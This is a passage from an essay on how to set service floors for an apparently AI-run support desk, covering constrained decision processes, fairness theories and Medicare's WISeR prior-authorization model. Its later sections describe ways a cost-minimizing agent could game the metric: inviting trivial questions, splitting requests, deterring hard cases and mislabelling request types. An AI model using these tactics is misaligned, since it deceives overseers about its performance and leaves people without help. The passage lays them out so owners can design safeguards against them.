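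In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), Ross and Varadarajan found that the two kinds of constraint are equivalent for certain classes of decision process, but that in many others they allow different policies and lead to different optimal ones. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018) state the equivalence for unichain processes in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives*. Under a policy that depends only on the current state, a unichain process settles into a single group of states and has the same long-run frequencies in every history, so the average along one history equals the average over all of them. The desk is unichain because the agent's choices don't affect which request comes next. The once-drawn mixture can still break the sample-path floor there because it depends on the draw made at launch, which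 the agent has to remember, as well as on the current state.

### A process with two branches

The constraints also differ when a process can enter one of several branches and never leave. Suppose a decision process follows one customer instead of the whole desk. On signing up, the customer receives device A or device B with equal probability and keeps it for good. The two devices break down equally often. Every fault in device A leads to a simple request, which costs 1 to serve, and every fault in device B leads to a medium one, which costs 3. The owner sets an average floor of 50%.

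The cheapest policy serves every request from customers with device A and none from customers with device B. It costs 50 per 100 requests and has an expected share of exactly 50%. It provides full service in half of all histories and none in the other half, so no customer ever experiences the 50% that the floor requires. A sample-path floor of 50% rules this policy out, because the share is zero in half of the histories. The agent then has to serve half of the requests in each branch, which doubles the cost to 25 × 1 + 25 × 3 = 100.

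If customers exchanged devices at random every few years, each history would spend half its time in each branch. The process would be unichain, and the cheap policy would meet both kinds of floor. A customer with device B would still get no help until the next exchange, which might be years away.

The choice of which history to follow matters at least as much as the choice of constraint. In the original example, a sample-path floor on the desk's history allows the agent to refuse all hard requests, but a sample-path floor of 80% on each customer's own history would prevent it from refusing every request from a customer whose requests are all hard.

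Sample-path constraints can also be handled in processes with several closed branches. Ross and Varadarajan proved in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) that if such a constraint can be met at all, a policy that depends only on the current state can meet it and come as close to the optimum as desired. They also outlined an algorithm for finding such a policy.

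### Haviv's objection

Moshe Haviv used a branching process to argue that constraints on expected frequencies can make an agent behave unreasonably. Without constraints, a Markov decision process obeys Bellman's principle of optimality, so whatever state an optimal policy has reached, the rest of the policy is also optimal for someone starting there. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that a constrained process may have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle.

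*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example with its numbers. Some states are undesirable, and the expected fraction of time spent in them may not exceed 0.125. From the start, the process moves with probability 0.5 into a branch that earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in undesirable states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a branch that earns $10 per step. Action b leads to a branch that earns $20 per step and spends 0.1 of its time in undesirable states.

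An agent that starts at y should choose b, since 0.1 is below the limit and the reward is twice as high. But an agent that starts at the beginning must plan to choose a, because b would bring the overall average to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. When this agent arrives at y, it has already avoided the bad branch, but it still gives up $10 per step because of what would have happened there.

The same thing can happen to customers. In the two-device example, suppose a technical fault makes it impossible to serve anyone with device B, and the average floor is 45%. The agent then has to serve 90% of requests from customers with device A to meet the floor. If the owner applied the floor to device A alone, 45% would be enough. How much help a customer with device A gets therefore depends on how the agent treats customers with device B, even though the first customer will never be in their situation.

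Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. In Haviv's example, the risk of the bad branch has used up 0.075 of the limit, so an agent at y has 0.05 left, and a is the best action within that. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give another example, in which the adjusted limit is looser. A person wants to limit the expected fraction of time spent broke, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. The optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win is so unlikely that anything done afterwards hardly affects the average. A service floor makes small groups easy to neglect for the same reason. If only one customer in a hundred had device B, refusing all their requests would lower the expected share by a single percentage point.

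Haviv recommended sample-path constraints, which must hold on every branch, so one branch can't make up for another. They solve the lottery problem, but Haviv acknowledged that no policy satisfies them in his example, because half of all histories enter the branch with 0.2 of the time in undesirable states. Chong and colleagues propose imposing constraints only where the agent's decisions have an effect, which in the example means only on the branches after y. The agent then chooses b whether it starts at y or at the beginning. This approach seems sensible for a service desk too. If a technical fault stops some requests from reaching the agent, a probability-one floor over all requests may be impossible to meet. The owner should then apply the floor to the requests the agent can serve and deal with the fault separately.

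### A limit of five, on average and with certainty

Many limits apply to the total over a short episode rather than to a long-run average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) compare the two kinds of constraint using a very small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. An agent chooses between left and right. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same choice. Going right ends the episode.

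If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. Every episode then has exactly 5 units of damage and 5 of reward. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the agent can instead go left with a fixed probability $p$ at every step. The expected number of left moves before the first right move is $p/(1-p)$, which equals 5 when $p = 5/6$. The expected reward is also 5, the same as under the first policy.

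Their episodes look very different. Damage exceeds 5 whenever the agent starts with at least six left moves, which has probability

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.335$$

About a third of the random policy's episodes therefore go over the limit. About 13% have more than 10 units of damage, and one in six has none because the agent goes right immediately. Only about 7% have exactly 5. Castellano and colleagues show the same wide spread for the random policy in a histogram of simulated episodes, and a single value for the policy that meets the limit with certainty.

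In another version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time but still earns its reward. The certain policy keeps going left until it has used up its allowance of 5, so it always collects a reward of at least 5. The random policy's probability of going left rises to 5/5.6, or about 0.89, but it can still end an episode with nothing.

In this example, the stronger guarantee doesn't reduce expected reward, but it does require memory. A policy that depends only on the current state can't count to five, and the only such policy that never exceeds the limit goes right immediately and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining damage allowance to the state. They prove that, with this number, the agent needs no other information about the past to do as well as any policy that satisfies the constraint.

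The support desk could use the same idea by keeping a count for each customer and running the round-robin policy separately for each one, starting at a random point in the cycle. A person's first medium request would still have a two-in-three chance of service, and the expected cost would stay at 120, but nobody's medium requests would go unserved three times in a row. People with hard requests would still have no chance of service.

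### Evidence that optimization concentrates help

The zero for hard requests follows from the desk's arithmetic, and research on a related problem, the restless bandit, suggests that larger and less tidy systems behave similarly. A restless bandit is a model for allocating a limited resource among many processes, called arms, that keep changing whether or not the planner acts on them. In health applications, each arm is a patient who moves between a good and a bad state, and the planner can contact only a few patients at a time. The standard method is to calculate a Whittle index for each arm and act on the arms with the highest indices. The index is the payment for leaving an arm alone that would make the planner indifferent about acting on it. It works much like the desk's multiplier, as a price that determines who gets help.

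Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 arms for 1,000 steps, activating 10 at each step. An equal division would have given every arm 100 activations. The index policy never activated almost half of the arms, and it activated 30% of them more than 50 times. The remaining fifth or so got at most 50 activations each, or about 1,000 of the 10,000 in total, so those 30 arms must have averaged around 300 each.

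Li and Varakantham explain how neglect in a health programme can lead to more neglect. A patient who never hears from a health worker may enter the bad state, where a visit achieves less, and the patient's index then stays too low for the planner to choose them. Earlier neglect has no such effect at the support desk, where a hard request costs 10 whatever happened before.

The simulation has a fixed budget, whereas the desk has a service floor. The planner always makes 10 activations per step and only decides who receives them, while the desk's agent saves money with every refusal. For the desk, though, a fixed budget would lead to the same choices as the floor. An agent with 120 to spend per 100 requests, told to serve as many as possible, would also serve all the simple requests and then 20 medium ones. In both problems the agent ranks people by how much a unit of the resource achieves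 and stops once it has spent the budget or met the floor. We can therefore reasonably expect people at the bottom of the ranking to get nothing, although the exact proportions from the simulation don't carry over to the desk.

Other researchers have described the same weakness. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) warns that an arm that could benefit but seems slightly less efficient than the others "may never receive budget". According to *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2023), index policies of this type provide no guarantee about how activations are distributed. In *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, Zamir and Hou (2026) still consider it a key limitation that the classical model maximizes only the total reward, when individual users often have their own service requirements.

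*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports a later simulation based on real records from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. The data covered 2,127 women eligible for these calls, with 71 calls a week. The existing system gave a reward of 1 for each woman who listened, and many of its calls went to women at low risk, who had other sources of support.

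Jain and colleagues first tried to correct this by hand. They gave low-risk women the same reward whether they listened or not, so that calling them would add no reward, and kept the full reward for high-risk women who listened. In the simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of receiving a call. A shortage of calls can't fully explain this, because 71 calls a week for ten weeks was enough to call each of the 597 once. The new rewards favoured high-risk women as a group but did not reward spreading calls among them.

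They then learned the rewards from examples. A health expert asked for calls to move from low-risk to high-risk women, an algorithm reassigned past calls at random within the high-risk group, and the learning method was used to find rewards that would reproduce the result. With these rewards, only 7 of the high-risk women had no chance of a call. So a planner that ranks people can avoid leaving most of a group without help, but increasing the reward for the whole group is not enough to achieve this.

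Field trials show why organizations use such rankings anyway. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on SAHELI, the system that schedules ARMMAN's calls. A seven-week trial with 23,003 women compared the index policy with a round-robin schedule and with no calls at all. Relative to no calls, the index policy reduced the loss of listeners by 32%. The round-robin schedule reduced it by 5.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The direct comparison between the two schedules was less certain (p = 0.098).

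In a later study with 34,453 women, roughly 35% of those in the treatment group received calls. No schedule could have provided calls for everyone, so this figure does not measure the effect of optimization alone. Going without calls did make a difference three months after the due date, when interviewers asked whether women were still taking calcium pills. Women who had received calls scored 0.306 on average, while comparable women in the control group, whom the system would have selected but nobody called, scored 0.244.

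ARMMAN's ranking makes sense because it directs calls to the women whose behaviour a call is likely to change, and calling a woman who would have kept listening anyway achieves little. The support desk's ranking lacks that justification, because everyone who writes in needs help and the agent ranks them only by what they cost.

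## Deciding whether a chance of help is enough

Before choosing a percentage, the owner has to decide what the desk owes each person who writes in. That question has at least four serious answers, and they lead to different policies. The policies to compare are the cheapest (120 per 100 requests), the even policy (200), the skewed policy (230), which refuses only simple requests, and full service (250).

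### If only total service matters

If only the total matters, it makes no difference which 80 people the agent helps, and the owner should take the cheapest policy.

The economist John Harsanyi gave this way of thinking its best-known defence in the 1950s. He asked which arrangement people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position within it. Someone who will write to the desk once, and doesn't yet know what about, has an 80% chance of help under both the cheapest policy and the even one. If the owner passes the savings on as lower fees, this person will prefer the cheapest policy, and so will everyone else who doesn't yet know what they will ask. The agent would then refuse people with hard requests under a policy they would have chosen themselves.

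But Harsanyi's chooser would care how much good the help does, while the floor depends only on the number of requests served. Suppose that help with a hard request does four times as much good as help with any other. An agent with a budget of 120 has 60 left after serving all the simple requests. It can then serve either 20 medium requests or 6 hard ones, which do as much good as 24 medium ones. Serving the hard requests does more good, but the agent then serves only 66 requests in total and misses the floor. So an owner who defends the policy that meets the floor with the smallest budget by its total benefit has to believe that help with a hard request is worth at most 10/3 times as much as help with a medium one.

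### Equal claims and equal chances

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory in a 1967 comment. Suppose only one of two people can receive a benefit. The decision-maker can give it to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. One person benefits either way, so the two options are equally good under a theory based only on totals. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives the second person "a fair shake".

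John Broome's paper *Fairness* (1990) explains why tossing a coin might matter. Broome distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give a person something because it is owed to them, from other reasons, such as doing the most good. In his account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, and there isn't enough for all, their claims can't be satisfied equally. A lottery at least gives them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute.

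If everyone who writes to the desk has an equal claim to help, this reasoning supports the even policy and implies that giving people with hard requests no chance is unfair. The expense of helping someone is a reason to weigh against their claim, but it doesn't weaken the claim. The cheapest policy gives the 30 people with medium requests equal chances, so its unfairness is in how it treats different types of request.

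A defender of the cheapest policy could reply that a lottery has already taken place, since nobody chose to have a hard problem and everyone had the same 80% chance of help before the problems arose. This argument works for people whose problems vary randomly in difficulty, but not for someone whose requests are always hard.

However, equal chances can't determine how high the floor should be. On Broome's account, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so giving everyone a 10% chance of help, or refusing everyone, would be as fair as the even policy. Broome also accepts that a large enough gain in total benefit can outweigh fairness.

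### Whether a chance can satisfy a claim

A person who needed help and lost the draw still has no help. Contractualists disagree about whether the earlier chance answers that person's complaint. Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual objections one at a time and do not add up small benefits to many people.

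On the ex ante view, a person's objection depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a one-in-three risk of refusal counts for much less than a certain refusal. On the ex post view, which Sophia Reibetanz defended in 1998, the objection depends on what ends up happening to somebody. If the owner knows that ten people with medium requests will go without help, ten objections count in full, even though nobody yet knows which ten people they will be.

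Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks the second is permissible, although about 1,000 children will die, because it offers every child the better prospect. He reaches a different verdict on a vaccine that is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can identify beforehand, because it gives those children no chance of survival.

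People with hard requests are in the same position as the identifiable children. The agent knows their type before it acts, and they have no chance of help, so they have a full objection on both views. The views differ about people with medium requests.

Even there, the ex ante view supports the owner less than one might expect. Raising a medium request's chance of help from 2/3 to 1 costs an extra 1 on average. A person who had to pay for this would do so if help was worth more than 3 to them. The 2/3 chance is therefore in their interest only if help is worth less than 3 to them and they receive the savings.

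Frick also requires that each stage of a plan be justifiable when someone carries it out. He therefore rejects a lottery that selects people for lethal medical experiments, even if the resulting cures would improve everyone's prospects before the draw, because once the lottery has picked a person, somebody must knowingly harm that person. The desk's agent also draws first and then refuses a known person, though refusing help is usually less serious than inflicting harm. If refusing that person merely to save 3 would be wrong without a draw, it is hard to see how the draw makes it right.

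The strongest objection to the ex post view is that it may forbid too much, since air travel and road building will almost certainly kill somebody and any service desk will make mistakes. But the owner can accept that the agent will sometimes fail and still insist that it never deliberately refuse someone it could help. For anyone who holds that only help satisfies a claim to help, the 250 policy is the only acceptable one of the four.

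### Greater need first

The priority view, named by Derek Parfit, holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. If people with hard requests are the worst off and those with simple requests the best off, this view favours the skewed policy over the other two policies that stop at 80%. Stopping there is odd, though, since serving the remaining 20 simple requests would cost only another 20.

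The desk's data doesn't show who needs help most. A hard request might come from someone who can't access the money for this month's rent, or from a hobbyist with an unusual machine. The agent's reward distinguishes requests only by cost, so an owner who wants to prioritize need has to record it separately and check that the agent isn't using cost as a substitute for it.

Need also matters in Broome's account, because stronger claims call for better chances. A weighted lottery gives the neediest person the best odds without excluding the others. Many people would think this favors the neediest too little when needs differ greatly, since a person with a minor problem could still win help that someone in serious trouble needed.

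### What an average can discharge

Kant distinguished perfect duties, which allow no exceptions to suit a person's inclinations, from imperfect duties, which leave some latitude about how and how far to act on them. For John Stuart Mill, a perfect duty gives a particular person a right to its performance. He considered charity an imperfect duty, which people must practise, but "not towards any definite person, nor at any prescribed time".

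An average floor is like Mill's duty of charity. It sets how much help the desk must give and lets the agent choose who gets it. Helping 80% of callers could be enough for a volunteer helpline that has promised nothing to anyone, but not for a company that sold two years of support with every machine, because each buyer has a right to that support and gains nothing when the company helps other buyers.

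Even an imperfect duty, which leaves some latitude in whom to help and how much, doesn't justify everything the cheapest policy does. Kant wrote that this latitude lets us limit one duty by another, such as helping strangers less in order to help our parents, but not make exceptions at will. A rule that always refuses the same kind of person because they are expensive to help goes beyond that latitude.

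Many desks have both kinds of duty, and an average over all requests mixes them together. If the simple requests all came from paying customers, the company would owe them help anyway, and serving them would already count for 60 of the 80 requests that the floor requires. The owner should apply any average only to the requests that nobody has a right to have served.

### Scarcity and saving

Diamond's coin and Broome's lottery are both responses to scarcity. The decision-maker can't give the good to everyone, so some people must go without for others to have it. At the desk, no one's help depends on another person losing the draw. The agent could serve everyone for 250, and leaving the losers without help saves part of that cost. Moving from the even policy to full service would cost 50 more, or 2.5 for each of the 20 people who now go without.

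The owner can answer that budgets are real limits too. A manager with 120 to spend per 100 requests can't choose the 250 policy, however strong the claims are. The four answers then become much more expensive to tell apart:

| How the agent spends 120 | Simple served | Medium served | Hard served | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal chance of 48% for all | 28.8 | 14.4 | 4.8 | 48 |
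| Hardest first | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 16.7 |

With a fixed budget, giving everyone an equal chance means 32 fewer people get help, and putting hard requests first spends most of the money on ten people. Broome accepts that fairness can be outweighed, which matters a good deal here. A mixed rule that reserves a small chance of help for hard requests looks easier to defend than any of the rules in the table.

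The manager faces scarcity because someone set the budget at 120, but the organization as a whole may only be saving. Whoever set the budget should be able to say what the other 130 pays for.

If the 130 saved paid for a second desk where every request was simple, it would help another 130 people, who may have claims as strong as those of the 20 who were refused. This is a serious argument for the cheapest policy, but it depends on the money being spent that way. An agent rewarded for low cost will cut costs just as much when the savings go to profit. And if the people it refused had bought support, they are still entitled to it, even if the company helps someone else.

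Refusals need no such defence when the person has no claim to the service, as when an insurer refuses a useless treatment. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports that Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, made $63 billion of improper payments in 2026. These payments broke the programme's rules, often because paperwork was missing, and KFF warns against treating them as an estimate of fraud. It is difficult to tell requests for services a person has no claim to from other requests, and some laws require the insurer to do this one patient at a time.

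### Laws that require individual decisions

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, tightened the rules these plans must follow on coverage from January 2024. Plans must decide whether care is medically necessary from the circumstances of the specific individual, and not with an algorithm or software that ignores them. Where Medicare has fully established criteria for covering a treatment, a plan can't deny it on other grounds. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review every denial based on medical necessity, and the plan must give the patient the specific reasons in writing.

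CMS's later guidance on the rule lets plans use software to help with coverage decisions as long as they make sure it follows the same rules. Plans must still base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

California has a similar law for the health plans and insurers it regulates, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), a licensed health care professional must still make an individualized determination for each member. The act also bars a tool from basing its determination solely on a group dataset, and from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

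Neither text forbids statistical targets as such. A plan could aim to approve 80% of requests, or use the approval rate to look for errors, but it may not refuse a patient whose treatment meets the criteria because it has already reached 80%. Neither kind of refusal under the desk's cheapest policy would be allowed, because losing a draw isn't a fact about the patient's medical circumstances and a high price doesn't make a treatment unnecessary. Making the policy deterministic would fix only the refusals by draw.

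These protections are also one-sided. The Medicare Advantage rule requires professional review of denials, so a plan may use a much cruder method to approve a request than to refuse one. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal is worse than an unnecessary approval.

### Payment for refusals in Medicare's WISeR model

A program can apply a standard to each individual and still reward refusals. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a six-year test of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies, using tools such as AI, review requests for selected treatments under traditional Medicare, so the Medicare Advantage rule doesn't cover these reviews. A doctor may treat the patient without submitting a request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

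CMS pays these companies out of averted spending. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets the payment for each qualifying refusal at 25% of the treatment's typical regional cost, subject to two adjustments. CMS first reduces the payment by the percentage of claims that its ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It then multiplies the result by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score. For a treatment that typically costs Medicare $1,000, with a previous denial rate of 10%, a refusal earns the company $225 with a high score and $202.50 with the lowest.

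The companies earn nothing for an approval, and their payment for a refusal rises with the price of the treatment. At the same 25% rate, the desk's agent would earn 2.5 for refusing a hard request and 0.25 for refusing a simple one, so it would again have the strongest incentive to refuse the people who cost most to help. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

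CMS relies on checks of individual cases to counter this. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal against Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. It loses that payment if an appeal succeeds, or if a resubmission sent within 120 days of the first decision succeeds. CMS argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time. That is plausible where doctors and patients persist, but a wrongful refusal remains profitable if they give up.

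The early record is troubling, although it can't show how many refusals were wrong. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of CMS records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, visits for epidural steroid injections fell 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other treatments fell 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

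WISeR was still running in November 2026, but its future was uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress as a rule (Congressional Record, 2026). It found that the model in effect transfers authority over these claims to the companies, because Medicare's ordinary contractors must follow the companies' determinations. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, and that a House spending bill that would have cut off the model's funding stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the model going expires on 11 December. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects another short extension of federal funding into early 2027.

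### Questions to settle before setting the floor

A chance of help is much easier to justify when the desk can't add capacity than when more money would solve the problem. If the desk has too few trained staff and can't hire more this month, some people will go without whatever the owner decides, and a lottery or a ranking by need is a reasonable way to choose. In the second case, the owner should ask what the savings pay for and whether the people who lose help would accept that as a reason. The owner should also check again later, because a shortage that justified a lottery at launch may have ended.

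The owner also needs to know whether later help can undo the harm of a refusal. Someone who waits an extra week for a new password loses a week, but someone who misses a deadline for housing benefit may lose their home, and later help won't make up for that. The desk should guarantee service for requests where a refusal could do lasting harm, even if it uses an average service floor for the rest.

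Asking again helps only when the next attempt has some chance of success and arrives in time. It doesn't help someone with a hard request, or anyone whose losing draw the agent has stored. It also has drawbacks that the service share doesn't measure. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that a WISeR company refused a steroid injection for Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state with severe back pain. He eventually got approval, but it took another four weeks.

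Finally, whether a chance of help is enough depends partly on whether the person can go elsewhere. A customer refused by one repair shop can try another, provided the first refuses quickly and gives the true reason. A household with a single water supplier has no such option, and a customer who has already paid for support would have to pay twice. When people have no alternative, the owner needs a floor that applies to each type or each request, because an average doesn't show whether a particular person will get help.

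## Writing a floor that protects individuals

To write a service floor, the owner has to choose the unit it protects, the period over which the agent must meet it, the required probability of meeting it, and the requests that count in the denominator. At the support desk, these choices can more than double the cost. The table shows the cheapest policy for each of five floors, with each type's chance of service and the cost per 100 requests.

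| Floor | Simple | Medium | Hard | Expected share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on average | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 80% | 120 |
| 80% in a window of 100 requests, with 95% probability | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 85.5% | 136 |
| Half of each type, and 80% on average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 80% | 155 |
| 80% of each type | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 200 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 250 |

The window floor costs 16 more than the average floor, and the agent still never serves a hard request.

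### The unit

Suppose the owner keeps the 80% average and adds a per-type floor of one half. The agent must then serve 5 of the 10 hard requests, at a cost of 50. It still serves all 60 simple requests and needs another 15 to reach 80, so it serves 15 medium ones for 45. The total cost is 60 + 45 + 50 = 155.

The agent now serves only 15 people with medium requests, down from 20 under the average floor, because each hard request it serves counts toward the 80 and lets it refuse a medium one. Each swap raises the cost by 10 − 3 = 7. If the agent must serve at least a share $f$ of each type, the cost is therefore $120 + 70f$ for $f$ up to one half. Above that, medium requests are at their minimum too, so the agent refuses simple ones instead. The cost is then $80 + 150f$, which reaches 200 at $f = 0.8$.

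Serving at least 10% of each type costs 127, only 7 more than having no minimum. An owner who can't afford 155 can therefore still give people with hard requests some chance of help.

The owner could instead require the agent to serve 80% of each customer's requests. In the long run, this costs between 120 and 200, depending on what each customer asks for. The cost is 120 if every customer's requests come in the same mix as the desk's traffic, because the agent can then refuse all the hard ones and still meet the floor for each customer. It is 200 if each customer only ever has one type of request, because the agent must then serve 80% of each type. If a customer writes only once, their realized share is either zero or 100%, so the agent must help them to meet the floor.

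### The period and the probability

A policy that meets the average floor exactly still misses it in about 44% of windows of 100 requests. The failure rate is below half because the 9.9% of windows with exactly 80 requests served count as successes.

A chance constraint requires the realized result to meet a target with at least a stated probability. Suppose the agent decides on each request independently, and $r$ is the probability that it refuses a request whose type nobody knows yet. It meets the floor in a window if it refuses at most 20 requests, so the constraint is

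$$\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{100}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{100-k} \;\ge\; 0.95$$

The largest $r$ that satisfies this is about 0.145, so the agent has to serve 85.5% of requests on average. It can do this with the lowest total, 60 + 76 = 136, by serving all the simple requests and 25.5 medium ones.

Longer windows need a smaller margin:

| Window | Expected share needed | Cost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 85.5% | 136 |
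| 1,000 requests | 82.0% | 126 |
| 10,000 requests | 80.6% | 122 |

The margin shrinks in longer windows because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the number served, a measure of its typical distance from the average, grows only with the square root of the window's length. If each request has an 80% chance, the standard deviation is 4 requests in a window of 100 (4%) and 40 in a window of 10,000 (0.4%). A window four times as long needs about half the margin, as a percentage of requests. A small desk with a monthly floor therefore needs a larger margin per request than a large one for the same assurance.

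The calculation assumes that refusals are independent of one another. If a software fault causes fifty refusals in one afternoon, they don't cancel out, and the owner needs a larger margin than the table gives.

Measuring service over a long window can also hide a period of poor service. *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) introduces a contract for outsourced call centres that measures service over a short period, such as a rush hour. It compares this contract with ones that measure service for each individual or over a long horizon. If people most need the desk at its busiest times, the owner should give those times their own window.

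Raising the probability of meeting the floor doesn't help people with hard requests. A 99% probability of meeting it in a window of 100 costs 143. For 150, the agent can serve every simple and medium request but no hard ones, and still meet the floor in 99.9% of windows. If the probability instead applies to each request, hard requests also get a chance of service, and a 95% chance for every request costs 0.95 × 250 = 237.5.

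An agent that counts its refusals can meet the window floor at a cost well below 136. It can save enough refusals for the hard requests still to come and use the rest on medium ones, which brings the cost close to 120. A person's chance of help then depends on how many refusals the agent has left when they write. The agent can also exploit the 5% allowance by refusing everyone in one window in twenty, which lowers its cost to about 114 and its expected share to about 76%. The owner should therefore keep the average floor alongside the chance constraint.

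### Which requests count

An agent can raise its average without helping anyone who needs help. Each additional request raises the number it must serve by 0.8. Serving an easy additional request therefore puts the agent 0.2 ahead, so it can refuse 0.2 of a medium request and save 0.6. At the desk, the agent gains by attracting any request that it can serve for less than 0.6.

An ordinary simple request costs 1, so it isn't worth attracting, but a question about opening hours might cost 0.1. If the agent invites 100 such questions, it has 200 requests and must serve 160. It can answer all the new questions and the 60 simple requests, refuse the rest, and report that it served 80% of requests at a cost of 70. It has helped 60 of the 100 people who originally wrote in.

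Splitting requests has a similar effect. Suppose the agent closes each simple request halfway through and asks the person to open another to finish. The desk now has 160 requests, of which 120 are half-size simple ones, and it reaches 80% by serving those and 8 medium ones. The cost is 84, and 68 people get help.

The agent can also lower its cost by driving hard requests away. Each request it refuses still counts in the denominator, so the agent must serve another 0.8 of a medium request to compensate, which costs 2.4. It would therefore accept any cost below 2.4 to keep a person it will refuse from being counted. If a long form deters all ten people with hard requests, 90 requests remain and the agent must serve 72 of them. It serves the 60 simple ones and 12 medium ones, which lowers the total cost from 120 to 96 while the reported share stays at 80%.

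The owner can prevent much of this by logging each request before the agent acts on it. The log should count each problem once, however many times the person writes about it, and leave out contacts where nobody needed help. It should count a person who gives up halfway through as unserved, unlike the call-centre reports that leave out callers who got a busy signal.

Fixed weights also help. The owner can calculate the share of requests served for each type, then combine the three shares using weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, based on traffic from before the agent's launch. Extra simple requests then have no effect on the result, because the share of simple requests served is already 100%. But if everyone with a hard request has left, the owner can't calculate a share for that type, so the owner should investigate any sharp fall in the number of hard requests.

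### Refusals within a type

Per-type floors rely on the agent treating everyone within a type alike, but an agent that sees finer differences has no reason to. Suppose the cost of a simple request is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, a medium one from 2 to 4 and a hard one from 5 to 15, so the averages are the same as before. Under a floor of 80% for each type, the agent refuses the fifth of each type with the highest costs, which lowers the total cost from 200 to 182. Exactly 80% of each type gets help, but 20 people per 100 have no chance of it.

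The owner could divide the types more finely. Splitting each type into a cheaper and a more expensive half raises the cost to 191, and splitting again raises it to 196. Each split halves what the agent saves by choosing whom to refuse, but the agent still refuses 20 people with certainty, the most expensive fifth of each smaller type.

Small types are also harder to check. If the desk receives ten hard requests in a month and the agent serves each with probability 0.8, it will serve fewer than eight in about 32% of months. To have a 95% chance of serving at least eight, the agent would have to serve each with probability of about 0.91.

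Giving every request of the same type the same chance of help removes the problem more directly. The agent sorts the request into a type, and a separate program, which sees only the type, makes the draw. The cost returns to 200 and everyone has an 80% chance of help. The owner then has to make sure that the agent can't choose the type to suit itself.

Mislabelling can defeat the other per-type floors as well. The floor that requires serving half of each type and 80% on average costs 155. If the agent labels all ten hard requests as medium, it can meet this floor by serving all 60 simple requests and the 20 cheapest of the 40 labelled "medium". The cost falls back to 120, and nobody with a hard request gets help. Someone other than the agent should assign the types, or at least check a sample of them.

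A maximum wait lets the agent delay help but not refuse it. If the limit applies to every request, the agent must still do 250 worth of work per 100 requests, though it can save on staff by moving work out of busy periods. The rule must say that closing an unsolved request doesn't end the wait. It must also cover every request, because a limit that applies to 95% of them leaves the other 5% with no deadline.

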